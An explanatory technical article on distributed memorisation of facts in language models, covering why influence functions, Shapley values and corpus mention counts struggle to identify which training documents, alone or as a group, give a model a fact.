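# Distributed memorisation of facts in language models, and why the training documents behind a fact are hard to identify

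## What it means for a fact to come from training documents

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set the parameters by pretraining the model, which means running it over a very large collection of text, much of it web pages, and adjusting the parameters to make the words that actually came next a little more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next word (Vassar College lecture slides, 2025).

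The loss measures how bad a prediction was. For a single word it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If that word was "Warsaw" and p was 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; if p was 0.01, it is about 4.6. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each showing how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. In its simplest form, training moves each parameter a small step against its slope, then repeats this with the next batch of text. After many steps, the parameters hold the combined effect of all the documents but no record of which document changed which parameter.

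A language model can complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" from its parameters alone. This ability is called parametric knowledge. In distributed memorisation, one piece of this knowledge depends on many training documents, but the model would still have it if any one of them were removed.

### When a model counts as knowing a fact

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of two things and the relation between them, such as (Warsaw, capital of, Poland). They hide one of the two things and test whether the model fills it in. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) count "Paris is the capital of France" as learned when the model ranks "Paris" above the other candidates on a list. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) set a harder test, in which the model must produce the answer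 without a list. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, answered correctly for 32.4% of facts.

When a model chooses from a list of candidate answers, its score depends heavily on the wrong answers in the list. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) gave an English model five candidates per fact. The model scored 68.8% when they drew the four wrong answers at random from answers to the same kind of question, and 55.2% when they chose wrong answers close to the right one. For capitals, these were the country's largest other city, the capitals of its neighbours and cities with similar spellings. A model that has only learned to associate Poland with Polish-sounding cities will prefer Warsaw to Lima but may not prefer it to Kraków.

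Whether a model appears to know a fact can also depend on the name used in the question. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) kept each fact fixed and changed only the name of its subject. In a preliminary test, the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia gave inconsistent results on 23.7% of the paired questions. For example, it gave David Guetta's occupation as "DJ" but that of Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, as "actor". They also found that accuracy correlated with how often an entity appears under all its names, often even after accounting for the frequency of the name in the question. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that pages about "Warszawa" may help a model answer questions about "Warsaw". Any claim about which documents gave a model a fact therefore depends on the test used to decide that the model has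 the fact.

### Reciting a passage and knowing a fact

A model shows verbatim memorisation when, for example, it is given the first half of an encyclopaedia's paragraph on Warsaw and produces the second half exactly. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, calls a passage that a model can complete in this way "discoverably memorized". *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from factual memorisation, where the model's output matches the content of a training text but the wording is completely different. The paper tests for factual memorisation by asking the model about facts that appeared in its training data only inside documents.

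A model can memorise a document's text without getting much better at answering questions about the facts in it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated documents about invented events, mixed them into ordinary web text at a rate of 5%, and trained existing models further on the mixture. Training on structured outlines of the events drove the loss on those outlines close to zero, but it improved multiple-choice answers about the events less than any other training set did. Varied documents about the same events, such as news articles and blog posts, helped more. However, there were fewer outlines, so the models saw each one more often, and this may have affected the comparison. Scores also rose on questions about events that the researchers had held back from training, so some of the gain came from learning the general character of the invented material.

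When a model recites a paragraph from its training text, the source can be found by searching the text for that paragraph. A search like this can't find every page that helped the model learn that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, because those pages don't all contain the same string of words.

Even an exact match between a model's output and a training document can mislead readers about where the output came from. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) examined by hand recited passages that seemed to occur very rarely in the training data. Some had additional copies that a string search missed because their spacing or punctuation differed. Others were templates or predictable sequences that an earlier version of the model could produce before training had reached them. When the researchers inserted new passages into the training data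 once each, a model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced at most about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average at a batch size of 128. They concluded that verbatim memorisation requires a fair amount of repetition.

### Three meanings of "the documents behind a fact"

People who ask where a model learned something may want any of three things.

Someone asking which training documents a fact came from may want **stating documents**, from which a reader could learn the fact, such as an almanac entry reading "Warsaw is the capital and largest city of Poland". Whether a document belongs in this category can be unclear, because readers also use what they already know. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii, which a text can state outright or leave the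 reader to infer from "Obama was born in Honolulu". Chang and colleagues used a second model to label passages as stating a fact or not, then checked samples by hand. They found error rates of 13% for passages labelled as stating the fact and 11% for the rest. Most of the mistakes were passages that implied the fact without strictly establishing it.

A page can contain both names in a fact without stating the fact. For example, "Flights from Warsaw to other cities in Poland" mentions Warsaw and Poland but doesn't show which city is the capital. Nadkarni and colleagues used search methods to match documents to test questions, then had GPT-5 judge whether samples of those documents contained enough information to answer the questions. Between 9.8% and 61.3% did, depending on the question set and search method.

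**Influential documents** are those that, by some estimate, raised the model's probability of giving the fact. Take a news item that reads "The ministers returned to Warsaw on Monday for the vote" and never mentions Poland. Nobody could learn Poland's capital from it. During training, though, the model has to predict "Warsaw" after "The ministers returned to", and the adjustment makes "Warsaw" more likely after talk of ministers, votes and seats of government. "The capital of Poland is" draws on some of the same parameters, so "Warsaw" can become more likely there as well. To a first approximation, one training step on a page changes the loss on a question by

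−η · (gradient of the question's loss) · (gradient of the page's loss),

where η is the size of the step and the second dot multiplies the two lists slope by slope and adds up the results. When the slopes mostly agree in sign, the loss on the question falls, whatever the page is about. Akyürek and colleagues tested a method that scores training examples in this way; influence functions, another family of gradient-based estimates, ask what would change if one example had slightly more or less weight.

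By the same reasoning, a page about Paris and France can help a model name Warsaw as Poland's capital, by strengthening the pattern of what follows "the capital of". Chang and colleagues saw both kinds of support when they ranked 365 million web passages by estimated influence on their model's answers. The model correctly answered "Addis Ababa" to a prompt about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the top-ranked passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a political science professor in California. For a prompt about another man's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which is a fair reason to guess Dutch. According to Chang and colleagues, such passages raise the general probability of an answer or support a guess from a name. The rankings are estimates, and some results are plainly noise. For a prompt about the city where Cadillac was formed, the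 top passage was a notice for a podcast about games and comics.

A document that states a fact can also have almost no influence on the model. Once a model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.99, the loss on that word is about 0.01, so training on one more almanac entry changes the prediction very little.

A set of training documents is a **necessary set** for a fact if a model trained on the whole collection passes a test of the fact, but a model retrained without that set fails it. Scores for single documents do not reveal which sets are necessary. Suppose a model needs any 100 of 1,000 equally helpful pages to learn that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. It still learns the fact if any 900 pages are deleted, but not if 901 are. Every page is influential and no single page is necessary, but a very large number of different sets are. Real pages are not interchangeable in this way, so the only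 direct check is to remove a chosen set and train again. Even then, the outcome varies. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results from repeated runs on identical data in identical order, which they attributed to noise from spreading the computation over many processors, so they averaged over several runs.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) name the first two meanings in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution finds training sources that influenced the model to produce it. *ContextCite* (2024), which deals with text supplied along with a question, describes a case where only contributive attribution finds a source. A model misreads a source and produces a false statement, which the misread source caused but nothing supports. Neither term covers necessity,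 the meaning that matters to anyone who wants to remove the fact from a model.

### Spread over documents and spread over weights

Other researchers have studied where in the network a memory is stored. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, found that a small model's memory of paragraphs was spread over many layers and components, although one attention head in a low layer stood out. For facts, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that two models with 8 billion parameters typically needed several layers to retrieve one fact, and that in about 80% of cases a different set of layers could also retrieve it. A fact being spread over many weights does not imply that it came from many documents. A fact learned from a single page could involve many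 layers, and one learned from ten thousand pages could in principle end up in a few.

### Searching for documents and scoring the search

The usual yardstick for finding documents is BM25, a text-search formula that never consults the model. It treats the query and each document as bags of words and adds up a score for every query word the document contains. A common form of that score, for a word t in a document d, is

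rarity(t) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b × length of d / average length)),

where f is the number of times t occurs in d, and k and b are constants that the user sets. Rare words count for more, so "Poland" outweighs "the". The fraction levels off as f grows, so the tenth "Warsaw" on a page adds less than the second, and long documents lose some of their advantage. For "Warsaw capital Poland", BM25 will put almanac entries near the top and the item about the ministers far down. The list would be the same for every model, including one that had never seen any of the pages.

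Researchers need documents already marked as correct to score a search. Precision is the share of returned documents that are correct, and recall is the share of correct documents that the search returned. If 40 pages state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland and a search returns ten pages, eight of which are among the 40, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.2. Chang and colleagues use "recall@10" more loosely, for the proportion of facts with at least one correct document in the top ten.

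Mean reciprocal rank depends only on the rank of the first correct document for each query. A query scores 1 if that document comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/10 if it comes tenth, and the measure is the average score over all queries. If the first correct document ranks first for one query and fourth for another, and no correct document is retrieved for a third, the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or about 0.42.

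Tests on facts nearly always count a document as correct only if it states the fact, because people can check what a page states but cannot see whether it influenced the model. The item about the ministers therefore counts as an error under all these measures, however much it contributed. A low score may mean that a method failed to find the influential documents, or that it found them but they do not state the fact.

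### Who needs the answer

A person who asks a developer to delete personal information might be satisfied if the developer removes the pages that state it from the training collection. If the aim is a model that can no longer give the information, removing those pages is enough only if they form a necessary set. The same problem affects unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget chosen material without retraining it from the start, because many unlearning methods begin with a list of examples to forget. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that single facts are hard to unlearn because it is very difficult to count how often a fact occurs in training data.

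Copyright disputes depend more on wording. Kirchenbauer and colleagues regard exact reproduction as the main legal risk and the memorisation of facts as a lesser one, so a rights holder can often start with a text search. Influence matters when the complaint is about borrowed ideas or responsibility for harm. In Worledge and colleagues' example of legal drafting, a lawyer needs sources showing that a generated document follows local law, and also needs to know which training documents it borrows from.

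Chang and colleagues searched for the training passages behind 1,592 wrong answers from their model. For 28.5% of them, they found a passage that supported the answer, often because the question had more than one right answer: the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor where the answer key had "comedian". Far more of the retrieved passages matched the question only in part, which suggests that the model was guessing from fragments and that developers may have no false page to correct in these cases.

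Removing hazardous knowledge, such as instructions for making a weapon, has the strictest requirement. The developer wants the model to fail however a user words the request, and ordinary textbooks may support parts of the answer without stating it. The developer can start by listing the documents that state the instructions, but needs a necessary set, meaning one whose removal from the training data would make the model fail.

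## Theory: why each document's contribution disappears when many say the same thing

The most direct way to measure a document's contribution to a model is to train the model again without it. The leave-one-out effect is the change this makes to some output, such as the model's loss on "The capital of Poland is". If the loss is 0.10 for the original model and 0.13 for a model trained without one almanac entry, the entry's leave-one-out effect is 0.03. Testing each of a billion documents would take a billion training runs, so researchers estimate the effect from a model they already have.

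When many documents state the same fact, a model trained without one of them still learns the fact from the others, so the true leave-one-out effect of each document is close to zero. This is the main difficulty with repeated facts, and better estimates of the effect cannot solve it.

### From retraining to a formula

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) brought them into modern machine learning. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the full derivation, which treats removing a document as a change in its weight.

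Let θ stand for the model's parameters, ℓₖ(θ) for the loss on document k, and L(θ) for the average loss over all N documents. Assume that training finds θ̂, the parameters that make L as small as possible. Now give document k an extra weight ε and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise

L(θ) + ε ℓₖ(θ).

Each document already has weight 1/N in the average, so ε = −1/N cancels document k and gives the parameters of a model trained without it. Calculus supplies the rate at which θ(ε) starts to move as ε leaves zero. At a minimum every slope is zero, so

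∇L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓₖ(θ(ε)) = 0,

where ∇ stands for the gradient. This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is also zero. Taking that derivative and setting ε to zero gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓₖ(θ̂) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ̂).

H is the Hessian, a table of how each slope of L changes as each parameter moves. It describes how sharply the average loss curves upward around θ̂.

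To get from the parameters to an output, let f(θ) be the loss on the question about Poland. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate ∇f(θ̂) · dθ/dε, and a step of ε = −1/N gives

(f without document k) − (f with document k) ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ̂) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ̂).

A positive result means the loss on the question would rise without the document, so the document helped. Apart from the factor H⁻¹, the formula compares two gradients just as the estimate for a single training step does. H⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which L curves sharply, because moving the parameters in those directions would quickly raise the loss on other documents.

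A model with one parameter, θ, shows how good the approximation is. Suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss on each is half its squared distance from θ. The best θ is the average, 4, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 10 shifts θ by (4 − 10)/5 = −1.2. The average of the remaining numbers is 2.5, so the true shift is −1.5. The predicted shift is in the right direction but a fifth too small.

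### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation requires training to end at a minimum, H to have an inverse, and the retrained parameters to lie close to the original ones. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets these conditions, because its loss has a single lowest point. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that neural networks often have many equally good minima, so H may have no inverse, and that developers usually stop training before the model reaches a minimum.

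In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the gap between influence estimates and actual leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- The formula describes what happens if training continues from the existing parameters, whereas real retraining starts from new ones and may end at a different minimum.
- Researchers add a small constant to the diagonal of H so that it has an inverse, which is equivalent to penalising any movement away from the existing parameters.
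- If the original training stopped early, much of the change after retraining comes from training for longer and has nothing to do with the missing document.
- A straight line replaces a curve.
- The calculation with H⁻¹ is itself approximate.

The first three parts accounted for most of the gap on every task, including language modelling. The last two were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

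Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate how a model would change if it lost one document while its other predictions stayed close to what they are now, rather than how it would change if retrained from scratch without that document. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, compares this to fine-tuning near the final parameters. The estimate may work just as well as retraining for finding mislabelled examples. It is less useful for determining whether a model could name Poland's capital if it had never been trained on a certain page, because the existing model can already name it and the estimate assumes that the model changes little.

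*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defends the connection between influence functions and retraining. It points out that the derivation works at any strict local minimum, where it predicts how that minimum shifts. The paper also proves that influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through the whole training run, if training lasts long enough and several technical conditions hold. The approximation leaves out movement in directions where the loss is flat. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. Language models seldom train for that long relative to their data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists incomplete training among the reasons influence functions may fail for language models. Another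 reason it lists is that leave-one-out effects tend to miss what documents do as a group.

### The coverage result and the Shapley value

In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, Bai and Zhi (2026) analyse a simple model in which training examples fall into groups, and one example from a group is enough for the learner to handle everything that group covers. A group with no examples in the training data adds a fixed loss equal to its weight. If a group has two or more examples, removing one leaves the loss unchanged, so each has a leave-one-out effect of exactly zero, although removing them all would increase the loss by the group's full weight.

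The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides the credit differently. Imagine adding the documents to an empty training set one at a time and recording how much each improves the model when it arrives. The improvement depends on which documents came earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

Shapley value of document i = average over all orders of [v(earlier documents and i) − v(earlier documents)],

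where v is the performance of a model trained on the documents in brackets. In any one order the improvements add up to the total gain from all the documents, so the averages do too.

Two pages, A and B, each state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and a third document, C, is a recipe. A model trained on A or B can state the fact and scores 1; any other model scores 0. The three documents can be added in six orders. A comes before B in three of them (ABC, ACB and CAB), so adding A raises the score from 0 to 1 in those orders, and adding B does so in the other three. A and B therefore each have a Shapley value of ½, and the recipe's is zero. Removing any one document leaves the score at 1, so all three leave-one-out effects are zero and do not distinguish the pages that state the fact from the recipe.

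In Bai and Zhi's model, the first member of the group to arrive gets the credit, and each member is equally likely to be first, so each one's Shapley value is the group's weight divided by the number of members. The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a model that needs any 100 of 1,000 equally helpful pages. The 100th page to arrive gets all the credit, so each page has a Shapley value of 1/1,000.

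An exact Shapley calculation requires measuring the performance of a model trained on each possible subset of the documents, which means 1,024 subsets for ten documents and more than a million for twenty. Shapley values also do not show which documents are substitutes for each other. Bai and Zhi tested this on data with ten groups. The ten examples with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 groups on average, while a method that looked for uncovered groups covered 9.7. The same problem arises when using Shapley values to find a necessary set.

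Bai and Zhi say their assumptions do not hold exactly on real data, and their real-data experiments used image classifiers. The assumption that one example is enough is especially doubtful for language models, which usually must be trained on a passage several times before they can reproduce it. If each document instead adds a little, leave-one-out effects become small but do not reach zero.

### A worked example with ten documents

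As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose ten documents state a fact. Let recall be the share of differently worded questions about the fact that a model answers correctly, and suppose it equals 1 − (0.7)ⁿ when the model has seen n of the documents. The first document raises recall from 0 to 0.3, and each further one removes 30% of the remaining errors. With all ten, recall is 0.972.

| Documents removed | Recall afterwards | True loss of recall | Loss predicted by adding single effects |
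|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.960 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.942 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.832 | 0.140 | 0.061 |
| 8 | 0.510 | 0.462 | 0.097 |
| 9 | 0.300 | 0.672 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.972 | 0.121 |

Removing any one of the ten documents lowers recall by 0.012. These ten single effects add up to 0.121, but removing all ten documents lowers recall by 0.972, about eight times as much. Deleting half the documents lowers recall by only 0.140, and nearly a third of the total loss comes from deleting the last remaining document. The Shapley value of each document is 0.972/10, or about 0.097. These values add up to the total loss, but each one overstates the recall lost by deleting a single document from this collection.

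An effect of 0.012 is also hard to measure. Two models trained on identical data can differ because training starts from random parameters and takes the documents in random order. Suppose that recall varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. To detect a difference of 0.0121 at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of success, a researcher needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.05² / 0.0121² ≈ 270

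runs with the document and another 270 without it. If twenty documents state the fact, the effect of removing one falls to 0.00034 and the number of runs in each arm rises to about 336,000. Removing all the documents at once, by contrast, has an effect so large that one run of each kind would show it.

### Why sums of single scores go wrong in both directions

The standard influence estimate for a group of documents is the sum of its members' scores. In the ten-document example, an exact influence function would give each document a score of 0.0101, the slope of the recall curve at ten documents. The estimated effect of removing all ten, or of adding ten more, would therefore be a change in recall of 0.101. Removing them actually lowers recall by 0.972, and adding ten more raises it by only 0.027. The curve is steep when there are few documents and almost flat when there are many, so a single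 slope underestimates the effect of removing a redundant group and overestimates the effect of adding near-duplicates.

The same thing happens with the average θ̂ of a list of N numbers. If m of the numbers equal x, removing them moves the average by m(θ̂ − x)/(N − m), and adding m more copies moves it by m(x − θ̂)/(N + m). The influence formula divides by N in both cases, so it underestimates the first change and overestimates the second. Removing the copies also removes part of what kept the average near x, which a formula based on the original list doesn't account for.

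Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found this pattern in real data. They trained binary and multi-class logistic regression models on five datasets. From each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data, and many made up of similar examples. They compared the summed influence of each group with the effect of retraining without it. The sums were usually too small, often by a wide margin, although they were not reliably too small for groups whose removal improved the model. An approximation that recalculates the Hessian without the removed group came close to the true effects.

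The summed influences still ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. They could therefore be used to identify which of several groups matters most, at least for logistic regression. Koh and colleagues constructed counterexamples showing that the sums need not rank groups well in general. When Heo and colleagues tested groups of similar examples, including on neural networks, the correlation between summed influence and the results of retraining ranged from strong to nearly zero.

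### Correcting for overlap within a group

Heo and colleagues add a term for each pair of documents in a group. Write uᵢ = H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) for the parameter shift that the influence formula associates with document i, up to the factor 1/N, and write u for the sum of these shifts over the group. Their estimate for removing the group is

(1/N) ∇f · u + (1/2N²) u · H_f u,

where H_f is the Hessian of the output being explained. The first part is the usual sum. The second grows when two documents shift the parameters in ways that affect the output similarly. It raises the predicted harm from removing a redundant group and, because the first part changes sign when documents are added and the second does not, it lowers the predicted benefit of adding one.

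They compared the estimates with the results of retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, the largest of which was a small image network. Their method had the highest rank correlation in all six, exceeding the plain sum by up to 0.67. They also used it to choose 13,534 of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Models trained on these examples scored 66.9 on average across seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for a random choice and 57.3 for the examples with the highest single scores, many of which resembled each other. Once the shifts are computed, each of the 13,534 choices requires a comparison with every remaining candidate, or roughly 3.7 billion comparisons in total.

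The correction still adds up the members' parameter shifts, so it leaves out the change in the training Hessian that Koh and colleagues found to be important. It is also local, so it becomes less accurate as more documents are removed. In the ten-document example, applying a second-order correction to the recall curve raises the predicted loss for removing two documents from 0.020 to 0.027, close to the true 0.029. For removing all ten, it predicts a loss of 0.280, while the true loss is 0.972.

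A group's total can also be small because its members' effects cancel out. Some pages in a group might make "Warsaw" more likely and others "Kraków". *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) divides a group into clusters with similar effects and recalculates how much each cluster should count. This predicted changes in small models better than the plain sum did. Both were compared with the response that Bae and colleagues defined, in which the model stays close to its current predictions, so the result does not show that the method is better at predicting the effect of retraining from scratch.

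### Averaging over training runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues address the noise between runs by treating training as a random draw from a distribution of possible models and asking how removing a document changes that distribution. In their network for predicting concrete strength, the correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out results was near zero for individual runs, but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of random starting points and data orders. They conclude that leave-one-out effects are real but hard to detect through the noise.

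Removing a training example can change the distribution of predictions across training runs even when the average doesn't change. In a simple curve-fitting task, removing one example barely moved the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. The most influential groups of examples also differed depending on whether influence was measured by the effect on the average or on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their groups for the concrete data and 11% for a set of handwritten digits. By the same reasoning, a document might have little effect on a model's average recall of a fact and still make it more likely that any given model learns it.

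Averaging requires hundreds of training runs, which is practical for a small network but not for a large language model. It also does not change what researchers measure. In the ten-document example, enough runs would establish precisely that the effect of removing one document is 0.012, but researchers could infer little from that about the effect of removing all ten.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

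Unrolling methods trace what happened during training instead of assuming that it reached a perfect minimum. When a document appears in a training step, it shifts the parameters, and each later step changes what remains of that shift. Mlodozeniec and colleagues calculate a document's effect after each step by multiplying the existing effect by (I − η × the Hessian of the current batch), where I is the identity matrix and η is the step size, and adding the document's own gradient whenever it appears. Where the loss curves upward and the step is small enough, the multiplication shrinks the effect. Later pages about Warsaw can therefore erase much of the difference that an earlier page made.

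*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates this effect exactly for all training examples at once. It works backwards through training from the final output, adding up each example's contribution at every step. This requires the model's state at every step, and storing them all would take too much memory. According to *GUILD* (2026), which uses the same procedure to select training data for robots, the computer saves only some states and repeats the training steps between them when it needs the rest.

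To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier, where existing methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%.

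These results depend on keeping the starting parameters and data order fixed, so they describe one model, not the average over many runs. Exact repetition may be hard in large-scale training, since Nadkarni and colleagues got different results from identical data in identical order. Training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in a document's weight lead to proportionate changes in the result. Many standard set-ups are not smooth. Training normally for a few hundred steps before starting the calculation can help, but the method then gives no scores for the data used in those steps.

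MAGIC also predicts the effect of removing a group of documents by adding up their individual scores. Removing documents at random hardly tests this for repeated facts. If ten documents state a fact and each has a 1% chance of removal, all ten are removed together about once in 10²⁰ tries. A method can therefore do very well on this test and still predict very inaccurately what happens when every document that states a fact is deleted.

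Each question requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so explaining 1,000 facts would take as much as several thousand training runs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* by running the backward pass on weighted mixtures of questions and estimating the individual scores from the results. Their two methods outperformed the available alternatives that used the same amount of computation, both on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters. Both methods estimate the scores that MAGIC calculates, so they also predict the effect of removing a group of documents by adding up the documents' individual scores.

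## Counting mentions: how a fact's frequency in the corpus relates to whether it is learned

A document's effect on a model depends on how many other documents support the same fact. Some developers publish their training text, so researchers can count these documents. Millions of pages are too many to read, so researchers usually count co-occurrences instead, which are sentences or documents that mention both of the fact's entities.

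### How researchers count a fact

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, counted a fact once for every sentence that named both of the entities it connects. They ignored capitalisation and accepted listed aliases, so "Boeing" could stand for "Boeing Commercial Airplanes". They did not check what the sentence said about the pair. "The train left Warsaw and crossed Poland overnight" therefore counts as a mention of Warsaw being the capital of Poland, but "Warsaw lies on the Vistula. It is the capital of Poland" does not, because neither sentence contains both names.

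Counting whole documents picks up the second example, but it also includes more pages where the names appear together by chance. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, using entity linking, in which software matches each name in a text to an entry in a database. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each quiz question, they chose one entity from the question and one from the answer, such as Dante and Florence, and counted the documents containing both. They then read one matched document for each of 300 questions. Only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while 27% contained some relevant information and 40% contained nothing useful.

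Pronouns and ambiguous names cause further errors. "Buffalo" can mean a city, a football team or an animal, and an article about a player may call the team "the Bills" or just "the team". Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, labelled all of English Wikipedia using its hyperlinks, entity linking and coreference resolution, which works out what "it" or "the team" refers to. According to a language model judge, more than 97% of the passages they retrieved mentioned the right entity, even when they retrieved very many. That share fell to 84% when searching for an entity's main name, and to 27% when searching for all its aliases without regard to capitals. These figures measure whether a passage mentions one entity, not whether it states a fact, so better linking does not solve the problem that Kandpal and colleagues found by reading.

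A count of zero can mean either that the corpus lacks the fact or that the software missed it. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no matches for this reason. Nishida and colleagues did the same in their study of alternative names, which left 4,284 of their 30,560 test items for models trained on the Pile, a large public corpus. Neither study can show how models handle facts with no matches.

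### Accuracy rises with the count

Kandpal and colleagues compared their counts with the accuracy of two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, which range from 125 million to 176 billion parameters. In the TriviaQA quiz set, the largest BLOOM model correctly answered about 25% of the questions that had around 10 matched documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

Models' lower accuracy on rare facts does not seem to come from harder questions, because people who were given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest matched documents. The fame of the entities does not seem to explain it either. Accuracy rose with the count of the question's entity alone, and with that of the answer's entity alone, but neither count predicted accuracy among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. Gottesman and colleagues later reached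 a similar result with a different question set. Accuracy was more closely related to the number of passages containing both entities than to either entity's own count or its Wikipedia page views.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect of removing documents and retraining. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a corpus of web pages, then grouped TriviaQA questions by number of matched documents and sampled 100 from each group. They deleted every document matched to the sampled questions and trained a second model on the rest of the corpus. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many matched documents. Both models did poorly on questions that had few.

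This is evidence that the matched documents, as a group, cause the model to learn the facts. It is weak evidence about any particular kind of document, because the deletion removed about 30% of C4, and many of the deleted pages probably did not state the facts. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. The comparison covered only questions whose documents had been deleted, so it does not separate the effect of the deletion from this general decline, although a slight decline is unlikely to explain a large drop.

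### Diminishing returns from each extra mention

Christoph and colleagues trained eight small models, with 172 million to 432 million parameters, on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each model had to pick the right answer from a list. The models scored between 26% and 33% on facts with fewer than 1,024 matching sentences, and between 79% and 89% on facts with more. The researchers summarised the relationship with a fitted curve:

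accuracy = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α,

where x is the number of matching sentences and α describes how efficiently a model learns from them. The values of α ran from 0.084 to 0.120. At 0.120, the curve predicts an accuracy of 34% for a fact with 10 matches, 49% with 100 and 62% with 1,000. Each tenfold increase removes roughly a quarter of the remaining errors, and at 1,000 matches one more sentence adds about 0.005 percentage points.

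The curve flattens much as recall does in the earlier example of ten documents. However, it compares different facts, so it does not measure the effect of removing a sentence about one fact. It also fits common facts badly. The model with α = 0.120 scored 85% on facts with at least 1,024 matches, but the curve reaches 85% only at about three million matches.

The studies disagree about which facts benefit from a larger model. In Christoph and colleagues' tests, larger models did better on rare facts but no better on common ones. Gottesman and colleagues trained models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters and found that size helped with facts whose entities shared at least 100 passages, but made little difference to rarer ones. Differences between the tests may explain some of the disagreement. Gottesman and colleagues' models had to produce the answer, while Christoph and colleagues'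 models chose it from a list. Partial knowledge can be enough to choose correctly, and it may be all that a larger model gains about a rare fact. Scores on common facts in the list test were also already close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement.

### Correct answers with no matching text

For facts with no matching sentence in the corpus, the fitted curve gives an accuracy of 12%, so the models apparently got some of them right anyway. Christoph and colleagues offer several explanations. Their simple matching may have missed sentences that state the fact. The models may have learned related facts that help, such as a politician's birthplace, which often indicates her citizenship. They may also have made an educated guess.

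Some of these guesses come from an answer prior, which is a model's tendency to favour certain answers whatever the question's subject. In Nishida and colleagues' tests, Pythia gave "actor" as the occupation of the baseball player Stan Coveleski when they misspelt his name, and it gave the same wrong answer for David Guetta's pseudonym. A model that outputs "actor" whenever it does not recognise a name will be right about many actors it has learned nothing about. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) proposes a similar effect for questions that compare two entities, where the model favours the entity it has seen more often, whichever answer is true.

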